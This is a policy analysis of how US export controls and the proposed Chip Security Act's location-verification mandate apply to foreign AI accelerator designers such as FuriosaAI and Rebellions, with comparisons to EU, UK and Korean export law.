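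The data-centre control partly reversed a long-standing practice. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. The new control regulates the delivery or later change of use of the chips that make the rental possible, but still not the rental itself. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so any of these details may change.

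### Five sales of one chip

Suppose a Korean company has designed an accelerator with the published specifications of the Rebel100 and can choose between a foundry in Korea and one in Taiwan. None of its buyers is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign companies and organisations that face special licence requirements.

| Sale | Subject to the EAR? | US licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Made in Korea, sold to a Korean company in Korea | Yes | No, unless the buyer rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |
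| Made in Taiwan, sold to a Korean company in Korea | Yes | No, with the same exception |
| Sold to a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese parent | Yes | Yes |
| Sold to a company in China | Yes | Yes |
| Made without any US technology, software or equipment | No | No, even for China |

**Made and sold in Korea.** The chip is subject to the EAR even if it never leaves Korea, because it falls under 3A090, was made partly with American machines, and the rule applies worldwide. Handing it to a new end user counts as an in-country transfer. That transfer normally needs no licence, because Korea is not a destination that requires one. The exception is the data-centre control, under which a sale between two Korean firms needs a US licence if the designer knows that its customer will rent more than about 730 of these chips to Chinese companies. If the customer starts such rentals only later, the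 customer needs the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty falls on whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale.

The result is the same if the chip is made in Taiwan and sold in Korea. Shipping the chip between them is a reexport, and the foundry has some duties of its own to BIS, but neither the route nor the foundry's nationality changes whether the designer needs a licence. Taiwan's own export law applies separately.

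**Sold to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia.** This sale needs a licence on two independent grounds: the buyer has a Chinese parent, and the destination is Malaysia. A third ground may apply if the data centre serves Chinese customers above the threshold. Moving the data centre to Korea would remove only the destination ground.

Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the data centre's parent company. If the data centre belonged to a Korean cloud company, a Korean designer would still need a US licence, because Malaysia is on the November list. If it belonged to a competing American cloud company, the sale would be exempt, provided that the seller reported it. Seoul is likely to raise this difference in any negotiation about a common regime.

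A designer that screens its buyers needs to check two ownership tests. The test for AI chips depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. A separate BIS test extends the restrictions on Entity List companies to any firm they own at least half of, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused that extension for a year in November 2025.

The chip needs a licence to be sold to China. On performance alone, it could get one because it is within the limits for the case-by-case review that replaced a presumption of denial in January 2026. Pillsbury traces the change to President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government.

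The other conditions suit American vendors but would be hard for a Korean one to meet. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. A designer that had sold 2,000 chips to American users could send up to 1,000 to China, and one with no American users could send none. The applicant must also show that the order will not take foundry capacity away from chips for US users. Every shipment must be tested before it is exported from the United States, which presupposes that the chips pass through the country. A Korean application that did not meet these conditions would probably face the old presumption of denial.

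**Made without US tools.** A chip made without the listed technology, software or equipment would not meet the production test. If it also never entered the United States and contained little controlled American content, the EAR would not apply, and its designer could sell it to China subject only to Korean law. But every essential machine in the plant, including the testers, would have to be free of US technology. The memory would also have to be made without it, because 3A090 lists high-bandwidth memory too and the foreign direct product rule applies to the memory stacks in their own right. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it "extremely challenging" to exceed the thresholds for AI chips without US technology, software and tools. No designer in the inventory is close to doing so, since all of them use TSMC or Samsung.

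### A licence requirement is not a design requirement

Where BIS has jurisdiction, it can decide which transactions need a licence and attach conditions to those licences. Under the China policy, for example, besides the testing and volume limits, the Chinese customer must screen its own users so that prohibited parties cannot get remote access. BIS could also require the chips to report their location, and a designer that wanted the licence would have to comply.

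But a licence condition binds only the company that applies, and only for the shipments the licence covers. A Korean designer that sells at home, in Japan and in Europe needs no licence for most of its sales, so those sales would carry no condition. Location checks are most useful on chips first sold to legitimate buyers, because those are the ones smugglers divert, but most of these chips need no licence.

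The November rule narrows this gap a little. It requires a licence for the five countries, which gives BIS a way to control sales to Malaysia and Singapore, through which many diverted Nvidia chips have passed. A designer might find it simpler to build one version of its chip with the necessary features than to make a special one for Southeast Asia. But that would be a commercial decision, and a designer with few customers in the region could just as easily decide not to sell there.

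### What a foundry presumes about a designer

BIS's second way to influence foreign designers is through the companies that make their chips, and it grew out of a problem with the first. A foundry sees a chip's layout but not the finished product, and BIS had found that customers misstated what their chips could do. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But some chips with fewer transistors still met the 3A090 thresholds, and a customer could order modest dies from a foundry and have a packaging company combine several into a powerful accelerator.

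In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any advanced logic chip it handles is an upper-tier AI chip, meant for data centres, unless one of three exceptions applies. The presumption covers chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). It applies even to Hailo's small device chip, which TSMC makes at 16 nanometres.

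The exceptions are as follows:

- the designer is "approved" or "authorized";
- the foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the transistor count is below a limit, normally 30 billion;
- an approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

이 reports that small designers without approved status have mostly used the last two exceptions. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung. The November 2026 rule closed both exceptions to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in the five newly listed countries. BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to pass the count. The designers covered by the rule can now overcome the presumption only through the first exception.

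The transistor count does not help a designer whose chip actually falls under 3A090. RNGD's published figures place it in the upper tier, so the question for FuriosaAI is what benefit "approved" or "authorized" designer status provides.

The status mattered a great deal when BIS created it, because the foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, under which a presumed AI chip needed a licence for every destination. That requirement is gone, so the presumption should now matter only for destinations where an upper-tier chip needs a licence. On this reading, TSMC could send finished RNGD chips to Seoul without a licence even if FuriosaAI had no status. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, and a foundry's lawyers may well prefer a customer that has the status to relying on this inference.

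Approved or authorized status still gives a chip designer one clear benefit. A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies ship AI chips for development, production or storage to private firms outside the D:5 countries and Macau, as long as those firms have no parent company in those places. For upper-tier chips, the exception is available only if the designer is approved or authorized. The November rule kept the exception, according to Morrison Foerster. Sending chips to Malaysia for packaging now requires a licence, so a Korean designer's status may determine whether it can do this without applying for one.

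### Approved and authorized designers

An approved designer is one that BIS has vetted and put on a list. The first list, in January 2025, had 33 names. Most were American, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The others included MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi of Japan, and NXP, Infineon and Nokia of Europe. The list had no Korean companies and none of the independent designers in the inventory, such as Tenstorrent and Graphcore. Intel's listing covers Habana's Gaudi chips. FuriosaAI is developing its next chip with Broadcom, which is also on the list, but that would help only if BIS accepted Broadcom as the designer.

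To join the list, a company must have designed chips or have credible plans to do so. It sends BIS details of its identity, ownership and record-keeping, certifies that it will comply with the programme and signs an agreement. A committee of several US agencies then considers its end uses, its compliance with US export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies and its ability to prevent the misuse and diversion of computing resources. The committee may request a site inspection. A company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau cannot qualify. A company that is refused faces no new licence requirement as a result and can apply again.

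Authorized status is a temporary substitute that does not require a decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A designer has it if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, if neither it nor its ultimate parent is located in Macau or a D:5 country, and if it agrees to give its foundry certain information. Group A:1 consists of most of the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which agree on common lists of dual-use goods to control. Group A:5 consists of close US partners, including South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and nearly all EU states. BIS reasoned that these places share the US interest in preventing diversion and that their companies are less likely to lie to a foundry.

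The foundry submits this information in a quarterly report. The report includes a questionnaire about the designer's legitimacy and any warning signs, such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a customer that seems to be overpaying. It also lists the name, model and quantity of the AI chips the foundry sold to that designer. If TSMC and Samsung comply, BIS already has a running count of the accelerators that authorized Korean, British and Canadian designers produce. An authority checking where those chips are would need such a count to know how many to look for. However, the reports stop once a designer moves from authorized to approved.

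Authorized status is temporary. Under the original rule, a designer could keep it after 13 April 2026 only if it had applied for approved status, and only until 180 days after applying. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for opinions and 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day would remain authorized until 29 June 2027. If BIS has not decided by then, the designer would have neither status unless BIS extended the period again.

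Israel's position is weaker than the other countries'. It is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so an independent Israeli company such as NextSilicon or Hailo cannot be an authorized designer, even temporarily, and can use only the approved list. Hailo can probably still overcome the presumption with a transistor count, but the November rule may not leave it that exception. Israel is in group D:4, and one account of the rule excludes all designers in D:4. But Israel is also in A:6, a group of partners that the 2023 licence requirement exempted even if they were also in D:4. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the excluded designers as those in destinations that face a licence requirement for AI chips. If the old exemption is back in force, Israel faces no such requirement and Hailo keeps the exception. An Israeli designer would do well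 to ask BIS before its next order.

### Could approval carry a hardware condition?

The approval criteria don't mention location verification or any other feature of the chip, but one of them would easily accommodate it. A designer whose chips report their location has better evidence that it can "guard against both the misuse and diversion of computing resources" than one that relies on its customers' promises. The committee could give credit for such a feature without changing the rule. BIS could also write it into the agreement that applicants sign, or amend the criteria. An amendment could take effect quickly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these rules from the usual notice and public comment requirements. The April extension, for example, took effect on the day BIS filed it.

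This approach has some appeal as a first step because it would reach exactly the firms that a mandate for US vendors would miss, and it would involve a few dozen companies at most. The December deadline means that many of them should be applying now. The approach could also make up for the quarterly reports that BIS stops receiving whenever it approves a designer.

Its weakness is that approval is an optional benefit. A company that packages its chips in Korea or Taiwan and sells them in countries where no licence is needed may lose little by staying off the list. Foundries could change that by refusing to serve unapproved designers, but US law does not require them to. BIS would have more leverage if it restored a worldwide licence requirement and exempted only approved designers, which is roughly what the AI Diffusion Rule did before complaints from industry and allied governments helped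 end it.

Imposing a hardware condition on FuriosaAI alone would also treat a foreign newcomer worse than the market leader, since Nvidia, AMD and the other companies on the first list were approved without one. BIS could impose the condition on existing members too, because it reserves the right to take corrective action against approved designers that raise security concerns. But using that power on all 33 at once, to require a feature that none had agreed to, would stretch it well beyond its evident purpose.

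### Enforcing the rules against a foreign firm

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties reach $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

In April 2023, Seagate, a hard disk drive maker with its operational headquarters in California, agreed to pay $300 million, the largest penalty under a foreign direct product rule. It had sold more than 7.4 million foreign-made drives to Huawei after the 2020 rule took effect, while its two competitors stopped. BIS found that Seagate had considered only the last stage of its manufacturing process when it should have considered every stage. An accelerator designer could make the same mistake by checking where its chips are packaged but not what equipment the foundry used to make the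 wafers.

Seagate had American staff and assets, which made it easy to fine. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, shows what BIS can do to a company that is mostly beyond the reach of American courts. In 2017 ZTE agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion to several US agencies for shipping American goods to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and issued a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply a company with items subject to the EAR. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks because it could not get American components. It paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team chosen by BIS to get the order lifted.

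A denial order would be at least as damaging to a small accelerator designer. The designer would lose its American design software, and it could also lose its foundry, because the chips TSMC makes for it are subject to the EAR. BIS could do this without collecting a fine in a Korean court, because TSMC and Samsung depend on American machines and have American customers and factories, which would give them strong reasons to comply with the order.

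But severe sanctions are not always usable. A denial order against FuriosaAI or Rebellions could destroy a company in which a close ally has invested money and prestige, perhaps over a paperwork offence. Milder measures depend on finding out about violations, and for that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs the help of foreign governments. In the November rule, BIS tries to get that help by warning that countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for AI chips or a lower status in the US export control system, and that foreign firms involved may face Entity List designations or temporary export bans. The threat is more credible against a transit country with no chip industry than against South Korea, which supplies much of the memory in American accelerators.

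### The objection from international law

Many lawyers and governments doubt that the United States is entitled to regulate these sales. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do. Some states also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home or threatens their essential security. A sale of Korean chips by one Korean company to another in Korea does not obviously fit any of these grounds. The only link to the United States is that American software or machines were used to make the chips, and critics argue that a product does not acquire a nationality from the tools that made it.

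Governments were arguing over the foreign reach of US export law long before AI chips. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no rule of international law gives a state authority over people abroad because they hold goods or technology that originated there. That September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver its goods despite the US ban. The court found that the American claim to jurisdiction could not be justified by nationality, security or domestic effects. The administration lifted the controls in November, after negotiating with its allies.

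In reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that advanced chips help China to develop weapons and improve military decision-making, and international law allows states to protect themselves against serious threats from abroad. A second American argument is that the United States regulates the use of its own technology, not foreign companies as such, and that anyone who knowingly buys American tools on these terms consents to them. American officials can also point out that foreign companies have complied with US reexport controls for decades, and that their governments have mostly complained without stopping them.

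If, as BIS says, it is extremely challenging to make such chips without American technology, the argument from consent is weaker, because designers have little choice about accepting American terms. The argument from security is much stronger for some of the five sales than for others. A sale to China, or to a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese parent, is directly connected to the threat that the United States describes. A sale within Korea to a Korean buyer is connected to it only if the chip might later go elsewhere.

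The present rules largely avoid the issue, because BIS claims jurisdiction over the Korean sale but in most cases requires nothing of the parties. No international court is likely to rule on the claim, so its practical effect depends on whether other governments tolerate it. Some have laws that forbid their companies to obey such foreign measures. A requirement to put location verification into every accelerator, including those that never leave their home country, would rely on US jurisdiction where its legal basis is weakest and give those governments a concrete reason to object.

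## Writing a US mandate that covers foreign designers

The Chip Security Act would come close to requiring location checks worldwide. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad, whether or not the sale needs a licence. A Korean designer's sale to a Korean customer would probably be covered. But no clause explicitly covers such sales, and several clauses are easier for American firms to satisfy than for foreign ones.

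### From House bill to defence bill

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the original version, the *Chip Security Act*, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026. In June Huizenga revised it again, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and offered it as an addition to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other measures to it.

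The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that month that the Senate's package of agreed changes would include the Chip Security Act. The last approval needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December and also approved two companion bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

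House Republicans then published a compromise text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) quotes a provision in the text that caps shipments to China and Macau at half of shipments to customers in the United States. BIS already imposes this cap as a licence condition, but if the cap became law, BIS could no longer relax it for foreign designers with few American customers.

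The reading below is based on the June amendment, which sets out the tracking mandate in full. The amendment is one member's proposal and has no legal force. Its wording already differs considerably from that of the May 2025 bill, and any version Congress enacts may differ again.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
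| Requirement | Location verification | Any mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion |
| Products | Listed control-list entries and similar entries | Listed entries and similar items, for data centres only |
| Who supplies data for a register of chips | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale or distribution |
| Competitiveness waiver | None | Yes |

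The one-year deadline leaves designers little time to prepare. Commerce would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. A designer could have only 95 days between seeing the draft rule and having to comply with the final one. Rehman objects that even a year is too long, given the pace of AI progress, and calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment.

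### Who would have to act

Under the central clause of Huizenga's amendment, Commerce "shall require any covered integrated circuit product" that moves abroad "to be secured by a chip security mechanism", but the clause does not specify who must secure it. The duty could fall on the designer, the server builder, the reseller or the buyer. The amendment leaves that to the regulations, for which Commerce must seek comment on "the categories of persons subject to this requirement".

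The exemption for foundries suggests that the mechanism requirements cover designers. A company that fabricates chips is exempt "unless the person also designs" them, an exception that makes sense only if designers are among those bound. TSMC would thus have no duty to secure FuriosaAI's RNGD, and Samsung would have none for the Rebel100 it makes for Rebellions, but Samsung would have to secure an accelerator of its own design.

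A separate clause would still cover foundries. It lets Commerce keep a register of each chip's location and end user, and demand the necessary information from "any person involved in the design, manufacture, sale" or distribution of an exported chip. Under the 2025 bill Commerce could ask only companies that held a licence or other authorisation. FuriosaAI needs no US licence for most of its sales, so the wider wording matters more to it than to Nvidia. The register is optional, but Rehman argues it should be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty.

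The amendment's product definition is narrower than 3A090 in one respect. It excludes chips for uses outside data centres whatever their TPP, while 3A090 excludes them only up to a TPP of 4,800. Axelera's Europa, which probably exceeds that ceiling, would fall within 3A090 but outside the mandate as long as Axelera did not design or market it for data centres. General-purpose processors such as Fujitsu's MONAKA are also outside the mandate.

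Another exclusion covers chips located in the United States. It applies to Korean and American chips alike, but it exempts American designers' entire home market, while every sale a Korean designer makes at home takes place in "a foreign country". Seoul could fairly complain that the mandate would cover Rebellions' domestic sales but not Nvidia's.

Some of these limits are weaker than they look. The exemptions for foundries and for chips in the United States appear in a rule of construction, under which nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to do certain things. The same rule covers kill switches, geofencing and location checks that require physical changes to hardware. Congress would not be ordering Commerce to impose any of these, but it would not forbid Commerce to do so under other powers, which the amendment expressly preserves.

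### Does the mandate extend US jurisdiction?

The mandate applies to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred to or within a foreign country". A foreign designer's lawyer could argue either that these words give the United States new jurisdiction or that their reach depends on what the EAR already cover.

The case for new jurisdiction starts with the June amendment's use of the word "any", without a requirement that a product be subject to the EAR. The amendment also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" in addition to the listed control-list entries. Huizenga's original bill extended coverage only to products in similar *entries*, so a product had to be on the control list somewhere. A similar *item* need not be on the list, and the change suggests that the drafters wanted to cover chips that the list misses, possibly including foreign ones.

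Several other parts of the text suggest that the mandate's reach depends on the EAR. The amendment takes its definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, where those terms concern items subject to controls under that Act. The mechanism must show whether a chip has been "illegally diverted", but moving a chip that is outside US jurisdiction breaks no US export law. The waiver clause refers to foreign products "not covered by the requirements of this section", so the drafters evidently expected some to remain uncovered. US courts also presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise.

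The better reading is that the text depends on the EAR. The phrase about similar items widens the range of products but not the range of transactions. Both readings lead to the same result for most chips now on sale, because BIS's foreign direct product rule already applies to every destination.

| Chip and sale | If the mandate depends on the EAR | If it creates new jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel100 sold within Korea, under present rules | Covered | Covered |
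| The same sale, if BIS limited its rule to certain destinations again | Not covered | Covered |
| Korean chip just below the 3A090 thresholds, sold within Korea | Usually not covered | Possibly covered |
| Chip made abroad without US technology | Not covered | Covered |

The second row shows why the mandate might not last. BIS could return to its narrower 2024 rule by amending a regulation, and the statute would then no longer cover foreign designers' home sales, even though its text had not changed.

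The third row leaves foreign designers a small loophole that puts American designers at a disadvantage. A chip just below the thresholds is still subject to the EAR if it is shipped from the United States, so Commerce could treat it as "functionally equivalent," a phrase probably meant to close loopholes, and require a mechanism. A Korean chip with the same specifications would usually fail the product test in the foreign direct product rule and stay outside the mandate.

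### Attestations, regional rules and local data laws

An attestation is the cheapest mechanism on the list, and the June amendment offers it first to American companies and their subsidiaries, provided they keep continuous and secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre near Seoul could therefore sign an attestation for its accelerators, whoever designed them, but a Korean cloud company using the same chips there could sign one only if Commerce determined that it was "reliable".

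The reference to reliable entities is new since March, when the clause covered only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. The change seems incomplete, because the proviso about secure control still requires a certification by "the United States-headquartered entity or its subsidiaries". Read literally, this prevents a reliable Korean company from qualifying on its own. Commerce would probably read the clause more generously, but a designer's lawyer would want it corrected.

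The chip's owner signs the attestation, so a designer's cost of compliance depends on who its customers are. FuriosaAI's known customers are all Korean. If they can't attest, they or FuriosaAI will have to pay for audits or a network of landmark servers. Nvidia sells many of its chips to American cloud companies that could sign the attestation instead.

Commerce could even this out, because it may vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party" in light of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept an annual attestation from any established data centre in Korea but require timed signals in Malaysia. It could also give lighter duties to designers that BIS has approved, or count inspections by a foreign government as one of the "various other mechanisms" the definition allows. The same discretion would let Commerce be stricter with a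 country during an unrelated trade dispute. Commerce must consult companies, outside experts and three other US departments, but it does not have to consult allied governments first.

The amendment also requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with data localisation or privacy laws, "providing flexibility" where those laws call for it. For example, a Korean operator might keep its detailed location records in Korea and send only the result of each check. Governments would need to negotiate who should receive such data. The clause would not help a designer whose own government forbade it to obey the US mandate, because such a law would block compliance itself, not just the movement of data.

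The text also gives designers something to gain. Commerce must develop incentives for companies to adopt the mechanisms, and the clause does not limit these incentives to American firms. The department's report to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the mechanisms. If BIS dropped the new licence requirement for such chips in Malaysia and Singapore, a Korean designer would have a commercial reason to comply.

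### The competitiveness waiver

Each year Commerce would assess how competitive foreign covered chips are with American ones. Under Huizenga's amendment it could then waive any of the mandate's requirements, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, if it determined all of the following:

- the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with US national security interests;
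- "any and all authorities" under the Export Control Reform Act have failed to deal adequately with a "sufficient volume" of uncovered foreign chips.

Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand. But the amendment does not define "sufficient volume", and whether allied designers reach it depends heavily on how volume is measured. Their revenue will remain negligible next to Nvidia's for years. They look more significant when measured by computing power, since FuriosaAI's planned output for 2027 could equip more than 13 data centres at the level where BIS's new licence requirement begins.

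Suppose the mandate takes effect, Gulf buyers who dislike American tracking order 100,000 Rebel100s without any mechanism, and Nvidia asks for a waiver. Commerce would first have to decide whether the mandate covers these chips. If Samsung made them with American machines, they are subject to the EAR and covered by the mandate. The sales would then violate the mandate, which is grounds for penalties, not for a waiver.

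Even if the chips were not covered, Commerce would have to show that its existing powers were not enough. It can already widen the foreign direct product rule, add companies to the Entity List and issue denial orders. Taken literally, "any and all" would require Washington to use every coercive tool it has against an ally's company before it could give an American one relief. Commerce would probably just show that those tools would not work instead.

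An allied government therefore gains nothing from the waiver just by declining to pass its own law, because US law covers its designers anyway. It could gain by making the US law ineffective, for instance by forbidding its companies to comply or by paying for production lines without American machines. A modest supply of uncovered chips would give its designer an advantage over Nvidia among buyers who dislike tracking, but a large supply could trigger a waiver that frees Nvidia too and removes that advantage. A government thinking only of its designer's sales would stay out and hope that the supply remained too small to trigger the waiver. If several governments did this at once, their combined exports might end the location checks on Nvidia's much larger fleet.

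The clause also counts foreign chips whatever country they come from, so large exports by Huawei could contribute to a waiver even if every Korean, British and Canadian designer complied. And because Commerce may waive "any requirements" and vary the mechanisms by party, it might relieve American vendors of requirements that still bind foreign ones. No sponsor has proposed this, but an allied government would want it ruled out before asking its companies to comply.

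### Industry's objections and Nvidia's own tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the objection and a reply from Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia, a member of the association, did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

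Foster has an interest in the answer, and what is feasible for Nvidia may not be feasible for a company with a few hundred engineers. The June text had already weakened that objection, though, because it allows audits and attestations as alternatives to timed signals and does not require any location check that needs new hardware. A small designer can't easily argue that counting serial numbers is impossible, but it has a better argument about cost per chip. Rehman questions the value of the audits because the text calls for "periodic" ones and does not require them to be random, so an operator with advance notice could hide the evidence.

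Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, as part of a wider expansion of its compliance programmes, Nvidia announced a Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds (specialist firms that rent out AI processors). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company as saying the aim is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Tom's Hardware had earlier reported, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that cloud providers in the region were joining a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

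Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no start date. The article also cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough for most purposes under the bill, where the question is whether a chip has reached an embargoed country such as China. The larger gap is that the requirement leaves out companies that run Nvidia chips for their own use. Nvidia can also change the requirement whenever it likes.

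Nvidia's decision also changes the politics for foreign designers. A company that already tracks its customers' chips will find it harder to call tracking an undue burden, which makes the waiver less likely. Nvidia also has a reason to want its competitors bound, since a neocloud in Malaysia that objects to Fleet Intelligence can turn to Rebellions or Tenstorrent. Faisal reports that at the Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks challenged Nvidia's chief executive for having lobbied against a bill that the company now supported. Faisal also quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three chip bills, summarising the tracking measure as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Her summary describes Nvidia's exports fairly well, but it doesn't cover an accelerator that goes from a Korean factory to a Korean data centre without entering the United States.

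### Wording that would settle coverage

Congress could remove most of the doubt with one sentence: "This section applies to every covered product subject to the Export Administration Regulations, wherever designed or made, and whether or not the transaction requires a license." This provision would bind every data-centre designer in the inventory whose chip meets the 3A090 thresholds. Claiming jurisdiction beyond the EAR would add only chips made without American technology, which no allied designer sells, and would give foreign governments much stronger grounds to object.

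To stop BIS from undoing the coverage by regulation, the sentence could refer to the EAR's foreign direct product rule as it stood on the date of enactment. Drafters should either delete the phrase "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" or add a numerical threshold, such as a minimum TPP, so that a designer can tell in advance whether its next chip is covered.

The statute should also divide the work between companies. The designer is best placed to supply the keys, firmware and instructions a mechanism needs, and whoever holds the chip should keep the mechanism working and report failures. The proviso on attestations should refer to "the attesting entity" rather than the US-headquartered entity, so that a Korean or British operator can qualify on the same evidence as an American one.

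The waiver needs the most rewriting. "Sufficient volume" could become a fixed share of the computing power sold in a region during the previous year, and a waiver could apply only to the region where Commerce found the problem. It should exempt American and allied designers alike. Commerce could count Chinese chips separately, so that Huawei's exports would not determine whether Nvidia and Korean designers had to include location checks in chips sold in markets where Huawei sells little.

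Wording that plainly covers foreign designers would strengthen allied governments' objections to US regulation of sales inside their borders. Congress could reduce those objections by adding that a mechanism satisfies the US mandate if a partner government requires and inspects it and it gives comparable assurance. A designer in Seoul would then answer mainly to Korean inspectors, if Korean law gave them the authority to act.

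## Using the designers' own national laws

Korean inspectors do not yet have that authority over a chip that one Korean company sells to another, and the other governments whose designers appear in the inventory also lack it over domestic sales. These governments' existing powers mostly concern exports. South Korea, Japan, the UK and the EU all require a licence to export the most powerful AI accelerators and can attach conditions to it.

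A government could require location verification in three ways. A licence condition binds a company that exports listed goods. A market rule sets what a product must do before anyone may sell it in the country. A purchasing condition is a term in the government's own purchase contracts. The table shows how each would apply to VSORA, the French designer whose Jotunn8 chip TSMC makes in Taiwan.

| Sale of a Jotunn8 | Licence condition | Market rule | Purchasing condition |
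|---|---|---|---|
| To a company in France | No | Yes | Only if the buyer is a public body |
| To a company in Germany | No | Yes, if it is EU-wide | Only if the buyer is a public body |
| Shipped from France to Malaysia | Yes | No | No |
| Shipped from Taiwan straight to Malaysia | Usually no | No | No |

A sale between two private companies in France is not an export, so only a market rule covers it. A sale from France to Germany is not an export either. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the European Union's law on exports of dual-use goods, requires a licence within the EU only for a short list of the most sensitive items. A member state may require one for other items if they are known to be headed outside the EU.

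The last row matters because nearly every designer in the inventory uses a foreign foundry. If a VSORA chip ships directly from TSMC to Malaysia, it never enters the EU, so VSORA does not export it from there. At most VSORA is a broker, and under the EU regulation a broker needs authorisation only if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that the goods are for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Taiwan's export law would apply to the shipment, but a French licence condition would not. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act is stricter because it generally requires a permit to broker listed goods between two foreign countries.

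### Where the export lists draw the line

Since 15 November 2025, exporters throughout the EU have needed authorisation for any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The entry, 3A501.a.16 in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), defines TPP essentially as the United States does, but it has no performance density test, no lower tier and no exclusion for chips marketed for use outside data centres.

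The UK had acted earlier. Its 2024 *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* required a licence to export chips to any destination if they combined a TPP of 6,000 with a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, not counting links to memory. In spring 2025 the government revised those parameters to target chips "most suitable for AI training", according to Chamber International's *TE 2025/06* (2025). In December 2025 it renumbered the entry 3A501.a.16, the number the EU uses. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), this was meant to align Great Britain with Northern Ireland, where the EU list applies directly.

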